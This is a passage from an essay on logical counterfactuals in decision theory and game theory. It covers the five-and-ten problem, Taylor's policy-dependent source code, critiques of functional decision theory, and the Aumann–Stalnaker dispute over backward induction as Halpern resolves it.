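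1. If there is a proof of S, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the program gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10 and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The program's own proof system can establish this by examining the code.
5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system of this kind that proves "if S is provable, S is true" also proves S.
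6. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Everything the program has proved is true. The material conditional does not imply the false claim that taking the $10 would have yielded no money. It is true only because the program does not take the $10, and the program does not take the $10 because it has proved the conditional.

One remedy is to make the program first look for a proof that it will not perform some act, and perform that act at once if it finds one. If its proof system is reliable, the program can then never prove that it will refuse the $10. The argument above also fails, because the program cannot rule out in advance that the new rule will make it take the $10. The rule prevents the mistake but does not explain what would have happened if the program had taken the other sum.

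### Different facts about one's own code

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor describes a robot that learns that its source code is A and then does X, although it felt able to do Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. The claim that it could have done Y seems to require a world where A returns Y, but no such world is coherent. Taylor offers two ways to avoid needing such a world.

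She calls the first counterfactual nonrealism. On this view there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y, and it makes its choice like this:

1. Before it acts, the robot does not know what it will do, so X and Y are both possible as far as it knows.
2. It works out what must follow if it does X and what must follow if it does Y, using material conditionals.
3. It chooses the act with the highest guaranteed expected utility.
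4. Afterwards it can work out that A always returns X. Every material conditional about doing Y is now trivially true, but the choice is over.

The robot can deliberate without any counterfactual facts, as in nonfactualism about ordinary counterfactuals. But step 2 exposes the robot to the five-and-ten problem. Taylor also points out that the view makes it hard for one agent to assess another's choice. An observer with a faster computer may know from the start that the robot will do X, and then the conditionals the robot relies on are useless to the observer. Edgington could assess a past choice by the chances at the time, but that doesn't work here because the chance that A would return Y was always zero.

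Taylor came to prefer the other approach, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a function that specifies what an agent does after each series of observations it might make.

1. The robot's actual policy is to do X after seeing that its code is A.
2. If it had done Y instead, its policy would have been different.
3. The same code cannot produce two different policies, so its code would also have been different, perhaps B.
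4. The robot would then have seen B when it looked at its code, and B can return Y without contradiction.

The robot's mistake was to suppose a different act while keeping what it had learned about its code. If we correct this mistake, what the robot sees now can depend on what it does later, whereas we normally assume that observations depend only on earlier acts. The programmers would also have had to write B, so the past would have been different, much as it would be on Dorr's account of determined agents.

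Taylor admits that the theory is not yet well worked out. Many programs return Y, and nothing in the argument determines which one to consider. Something would also have had to lead the programmers to write different code. She suggests that this could be a difference in the laws of physics, the initial conditions, random events or facts about which agent one is, but she does not choose among them.

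This affects what the robot does. Suppose it has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite that experience. One critic of Taylor's proposal worries that the most plausible worlds containing such a program may be very unlike ours, and that going right may usually pay $100 there. The robot would then go right and get $5. Taylor replies that imagining a perfect utility maximiser choosing the worse option would be even stranger. That may be true, but the robot needs to imagine a world with the same payoffs as its own, and a coherent world need not have them. A rule that kept the payoffs fixed would solve this problem, but in Newcomb's problem the rule would also have to specify whether the contents of the box stay fixed.

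### Changing what logical words mean

Kocurek and Jerzak argue that when we judge a logical counterfactual (a "counterlogical") false, we have shifted the conventions that govern words such as "not" and "and". They extend Einheuser's distinction between imagining a different world and imagining different conventions for describing it, which explained how Pluto could "still be a planet" if astronomers had kept their old definition.

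Their example is the claim that the moon would be made of green cheese if the Liar sentence were both true and not true. The Liar sentence describes itself as untrue, and some logicians hold that it is both true and not true. We can reject the conditional by adopting those logicians' logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. If we insist on the classical meanings of "not" and "and", we can no longer make sense of the antecedent, and the conditional is trivially true. A convention assigns each logical word an operation on sets of possible worlds. The classical "not", for instance, takes the set of worlds where a sentence is true and returns all the others. When we evaluate a counterfactual, we can change this assignment as well as the world we are considering.

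Kocurek and Jerzak do not discuss decisions, and on the simplest reading their proposal would not help an agent make one. If we changed only our conventions, so that "the code takes both boxes" counted as true, the machine's arm would still pick up one box and the bank balance would be the same. An agent who wants money therefore has no reason to care about the new description.

But a conditional can change both the world we imagine and the convention we use to describe it. They suggest that when we suppose that water is hydrogen peroxide, we may be imagining lakes full of hydrogen peroxide and deciding to call it "water". Similarly, an agent could imagine a world where a different program runs, takes both boxes and finds the transparent box empty, and agree to call it "this program". That world is possible and has a definite payoff, so she can use it to compare acts. It closely resembles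 the world Taylor describes, in which the robot's code is B. The change in language explains how "this program takes both boxes" can be true there, but the agent still needs a reason to imagine that world rather than one where the new program finds the million.

### Objections to functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejects the theory's advice about the visible million and thinks it is rational to take both boxes, even though most people who would do so leave with only $1,000. In another case, an agent can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. Refusing can be the right choice under functional decision theory, because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats, but Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay once she has received one.

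Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that Newcomb's problem just rewards irrational people. They agree that it would be unfair to reward agents for choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But the predictor responds only to what agents will choose, not to how they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. This answers the complaint, but Schwarz can grant that the game is fair and still say that an agent who sees the million loses $1,000 by leaving the other box.

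The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme case, in which the agent can die. She must take either the left box or the right box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if and only if it predicted that she would take the right one. It has left a note saying that it did predict this, so she knows the bomb is there. Under functional decision theory, she should still take the left box. Even if death is as bad as losing $10 billion, the policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of far less than a cent, because the predictor will almost certainly predict that choice and leave the bomb out. MacAskill finds it absurd to burn to death to save $100. A defender can say that a good policy has had an extraordinarily unlucky result, but the agent knows from the note, before she chooses, that she is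 in the unlucky case.

MacAskill also asks when two things compute the same function. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer and leaves it off every negative one. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours seems to depend on how its users read the sign, and MacAskill doubts that any further fact settles the question. He makes a similar argument about predictors. A simple one might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, while a more sophisticated one might simulate the agent in full. Functional decision theory must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one somewhere between these two predictors, although nothing important seems to happen at that point.

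A later proposal, pragmatic functional decision theory, sets logical counterfactuals aside and does not try to define sameness of algorithms in general. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. Find the act that CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process once their inputs and outputs have been relabelled. The foreign calculator matches ours in this sense, because we can translate its answers by changing the signs.
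3. For each match, find the best way of responding to inputs on the assumption that the other process responds in the same way, allowing for the chance that the match is not real.
4. Follow the best of these responses if it beats the act from step 1, and otherwise follow CDT.

If a predictor relies on nationality or a gene, the agent finds no process that matches her decision, so she takes both boxes. If it simulates her, she takes one. She does not need to be sure about this. Let q be her credence that the predictor simulates her perfectly, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the opaque box do not depend on her choice. Taking one box gains her $999,000 if there is a simulation and loses her $1,000 if there is not:

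U(one box) − U(both boxes) = q·999,000 − (1 − q)·1,000 = q·1,000,000 − 1,000

She should take one box if q is greater than 0.001. This makes MacAskill's switch less mysterious, because it happens where the evidence for a useful match becomes good enough. Engineers can gather such evidence in ordinary ways, such as comparing the code of two programs or running both on many inputs to look for one where their outputs differ.

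In the third step, she must still assume, for each response she considers, that the simulation responds as she does. If she and the simulation are fixed programs, all but one of these assumptions are logically impossible. The proposal restricts how far she may reason from them, so that she stops before reaching a contradiction. That may be enough for a working program, but the restriction is part of the program's design. A causalist could design a program that keeps the simulation's output fixed while varying its own, and could restrict its reasoning in the same way.

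## Counterfactuals about moves in a game

In a game played in turns, the other players see each move before they respond, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, which makes its prediction before the agent chooses. A player considering a move therefore has to ask what the others would do if she made it, and the answer can matter even when everyone knows that she won't.

Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. At each branching point, one player chooses a move from the branches available, and every path ends in a payoff for each player. In the game below, a player ends the game by going down or continues it by going across, and both players can see all earlier moves.

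| Turn | If the player goes down | If the player goes across |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's first move | Each gets 2 | Bob moves next |
| Bob's move | Each gets 1 | Ann moves again |
| Ann's second move | Each gets 0 | Each gets 3 |

Backward induction solves the game by starting from the last move. At her second move, Ann would go across, because 3 is better than 0. Bob can therefore expect 3 from going across and 1 from going down, so he would go across too. Ann can then expect 3 from going across at her first move and 2 from going down, so she goes across and they end up with 3 each. Theorists have disagreed about whether rational players must reach this outcome, even though Ann and Bob want exactly the same thing.

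### Aumann's theorem

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that players reach the backward-induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge. By his definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, a fact is common knowledge if it is true, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem excludes ties between payoffs because they could give backward induction more than one answer, although according to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) it needs to exclude only the relevant ones.

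The theorem uses a demanding notion of rationality. A player is "substantively rational" if he would act rationally at every point where it could be his turn, including points he knows play will not reach. But the standard for a single choice is weak, because a choice is irrational only if the player knows that another would give him more.

Critics objected to the claims about points that play will not reach. The objection is easiest to see in the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. This is a version with four moves:

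| Turn | If the player goes down, Ann and Bob get |
|---|---|
| Ann's first move | 2 and 1 |
| Bob's first move | 1 and 4 |
| Ann's second move | 4 and 3 |
| Bob's second move | 3 and 6 |

If Bob goes across at the end, Ann gets 6 and Bob gets 5. By backward induction, whoever has the move should go down, so Ann ends the game at once, although both would do better if they kept going across. She reasons that if she went across, Bob would go down, because he would expect her to go down next. But if she did go across, Bob would have seen her do something that a rational player was not supposed to do. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, describe a similar game in which a player in Bob's position must conclude either that the first player made a mistake or that she was wrong or unsure about him. In both cases, their rationality is not common knowledge. The economist Ken Binmore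 questioned backward induction in 1987 and maintained that rational players would not necessarily keep to it after such a deviation.

In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) calls the objection unsound, but also shows how to avoid it in this game. He assumes only that the players choose rationally at the points that play reaches, which he calls material rationality, and that this is common knowledge at the start. His proof therefore needs no assumption about what a player would do at a point that play does not reach. Suppose Ann's second move is the last one that play could reach. When Bob goes across just before it, he knows that Ann will end the game there and leave him with 3, although he could have had 4 by going down. A rational Bob would have gone down, so play could not have reached Ann's second move. The same argument rules out every other point after Ann's first move, so she must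 end the game at once.

Aumann acknowledges that this method does not work for every game, and it fails in the three-move game. Suppose Ann goes down at her first move because she knows that Bob would go down at his. Her choice is rational, since she gets 2 instead of 1. Bob never moves, so he never makes an irrational choice, and both of them can know all of this. They still end up with 2 each instead of 3. To rule this out, Aumann has to say that Bob would be irrational to go down, even though Bob never faces that choice.

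### Halpern's diagnosis

In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, first published in 1996, Stalnaker analysed games with an explicit account of such counterfactuals. He held that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward-induction outcome. Aumann proved that it does, apparently using the same definitions. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern shows that both theorems are correct, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently.

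Halpern's model, as Pacuit and Roy present it, has five possible states of the three-move game. Each state specifies what the players would do at every turn, even if play never reaches that turn. Ann always knows which state is actual, but Bob does not always know.

| State | Ann's first move | Bob's move | Ann's second move | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Down | Down | Across | w₁ |
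| w₂ | Across | Down | Across | w₂, w₃ |
| w₃ | Across | Down | Down | w₂, w₃ |
| w₄ | Across | Across | Across | w₄ |
| w₅ | Across | Across | Down | w₅ |

Suppose w₁ is the actual state, so Ann goes down at once. To decide whether both players are substantively rational, we have to judge Bob's plan to go down if he gets a turn.

On Aumann's interpretation, we judge Bob's plan by what he knows in w₁. He knows that Ann would go across at her second move, so he knows that he would get 3 by going across and only 1 by going down. His plan to go down is therefore irrational, so the players' rationality is not common knowledge in w₁, and w₁ is not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem.

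On Stalnaker's interpretation, we first ask which state would be actual if play reached Bob's turn, and then judge the plan by what Bob knows in that state. A selection function f, like the one in Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, takes a state w and a point v in the tree and returns the closest state in which play reaches v. It obeys three rules:

- Play reaches v in f(w, v).
- If play already reaches v in w, then f(w, v) is w.
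- From v onwards, the players' plans in f(w, v) are the same as in w.

If v is Bob's turn, f(w₁, v) has to be w₂, the only state in which Ann starts by going across and the later plans are the same as in w₁. But in w₂ Bob cannot rule out w₃, where Ann goes down at her second move and they both get nothing. He no longer knows that going across is better, so his plan to go down is rational.

Ann's choices are also rational. If v is her second move, f(w₁, v) is w₄, where she goes across and gets 3. At her first move, she knows that Bob would go down, so she takes 2 instead of 1. Both players are therefore rational in Stalnaker's sense. This is common knowledge because both know that w₁ is the actual state, but they still don't reach the backward-induction outcome.

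The third rule keeps the players' plans the same but allows their beliefs to change. In w₁ Bob is sure that Ann would go across at her second move, yet if she surprised him at her first, he would no longer be sure. Halpern gets Aumann's result back by adding a fourth rule:

- If a player would consider some course of later play possible in f(w, v), he already considers it possible in w.

The model above breaks this rule, because Bob considers it possible in w₂, but not in w₁, that Ann will go down at her second move. When the rule holds, we can reason backwards again. Everyone knows that Ann would go across at her second move, and nothing she does at her first move can make Bob doubt it. He would therefore go across, and since Ann knows this, she goes across too. Halpern notes that the rule stops a surprise from adding possibilities but not from removing them, because Aumann's theorem does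 not require the second restriction.

The first three rules leave only w₂ to choose as the closest state, so the dispute is about what Bob would believe in that state rather than which state is closest, as it was with Lewis's rankings of worlds.

### How the first move changes

Aumann notes that his centipede theorem also holds if rational players maximise expected utility. In the three-move game, this standard makes it harder to justify Bob's going down. The weak standard allows him to go down if he merely thinks it possible that Ann will go down later. If he maximises expected utility and his credence that she will is q, going across has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) and going down has a payoff of 1. He should therefore go down only if q is at least 2/3, which means he must think that she will probably give up a payoff of 3.

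Ann's choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. If r is her credence that he would go across, and she would go across herself at her second move, then going across at her first has an expected payoff of

3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r

Going down gets her 2, so she should go across if r is greater than 1/2. She goes across if she is sure that Bob would keep trusting her, and down if she is sure that he would lose confidence in her. In the second case she is right to go down, even though she knows that she would not make the mistake he would fear.

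Bob could explain Ann's move without losing confidence in her rationality. Before play starts, he believes that Ann is rational and that she knows he plans to go down. Together these beliefs imply that she will go down. If he then sees her go across, he has to give up at least one of them, much as someone who supposes that a dry, unlit match had been struck has to give up either the belief that it was dry or the belief that it didn't light. If he gives up the belief that she is rational, he has some reason to fear another mistake. If he decides that she expected him to go across, her move made sense, and he should go across too.

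In Halpern's model, Bob takes the first course. Ann knows in both w₂ and w₃ that he will go down, so he must think she went across knowing it would lower her payoff. In a different model, he can take the second course.

### What would make one interpretation right

Much of this looks like a choice of definition. Aumann and Stalnaker defined "substantively rational" differently, and each proved something true about his own notion. The payoffs and the statement that everyone is rational do not determine how Bob would react to a surprise, so a theorist has to specify it, much as the writer of a puzzle has to say whether a box would still hold the money if the agent chose differently. Halpern leaves open which properties a selection function should have. He mentions, but does not adopt, a further rule that might be reasonable. Under this rule, if play reaches v in any state that the player already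 considers possible, the selected state must also be one that the player considers possible.

But the definition of "rational" does not affect what Ann gets. If Bob would in fact go down after seeing her go across, she will get 1 by going across. Stalnaker separates the reasoning of the players in a model from the reasoning of the theorist who builds it. Ann, as a player, has to predict what Bob would do, whichever definition the theorist chooses.

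What Ann has to predict is plausibly Bob's disposition to revise his beliefs. People differ in this way. A chess player who sees a grandmaster give away a queen will probably look for a trap, but he may just take the queen if his opponent is a beginner. Ann could learn about Bob's disposition from how he has reacted to surprises in other games. An experimenter could test it without Ann's making the move, by telling Bob that she had gone across and watching what he did. If Ann does have to predict this disposition, she needs Stalnaker's interpretation, and Aumann's leads her to the same choice whenever a surprise would not change Bob's beliefs about later play.

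A realist should be careful about how much this establishes, because we describe Bob's disposition with another counterfactual, about what he would think if he saw Ann go across. We cannot replace this counterfactual with an ordinary conditional probability, which is undefined here because Bob is certain in w₁ that Ann will go down. The realist has to say that something about Bob's present state of mind settles how he would respond. This is easy to believe of an actual person who has played many games, but less so of someone who has never considered that Ann might go across.

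Bob's disposition might also be bad. Pacuit and Roy report that the dominant account of backward induction by 2012 relied on "strong belief", a belief that a person keeps until he receives information that contradicts it. If Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational, he will keep believing it when she goes across, because a rational Ann could have done so hoping that he would follow. He then expects her to go across again, and he goes across himself. This seems a sensible way to reason in this game, since Bob can explain her move without assuming that she blundered. But if he has good evidence that Ann is careless, strong belief in her rationality may be a mistake, so rationality alone does not require it.

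Conventions can also influence the players themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg, who hold that a game has a "context", including history and conventions, which leads players to rule out certain beliefs. Suppose people in Ann and Bob's town always treat an unexpected move across as an invitation to continue. Bob would then go across, and Ann should too. This convention, like the one about which side of the road to drive on, changes what would happen by changing what people do. An outsider who didn't know the custom would still be wrong to say that Bob would go down.

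Another approach avoids the question by leaving unreached points out of the model. Bonanno (2013), in *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction*, uses the beliefs players actually hold when they choose, without counterfactuals about how they would have revised them. In a later paper, Bonanno uses states that describe only actual play, together with a player's beliefs about what each available action would lead to. A theorist then doesn't have to say what Bob would believe at a turn he never gets. But Ann still needs a belief about what going across would lead to, and that belief can be wrong. If she goes down because she wrongly thinks Bob would lose confidence in her, they each get 2, and nothing in the game shows her that they could have had 3.
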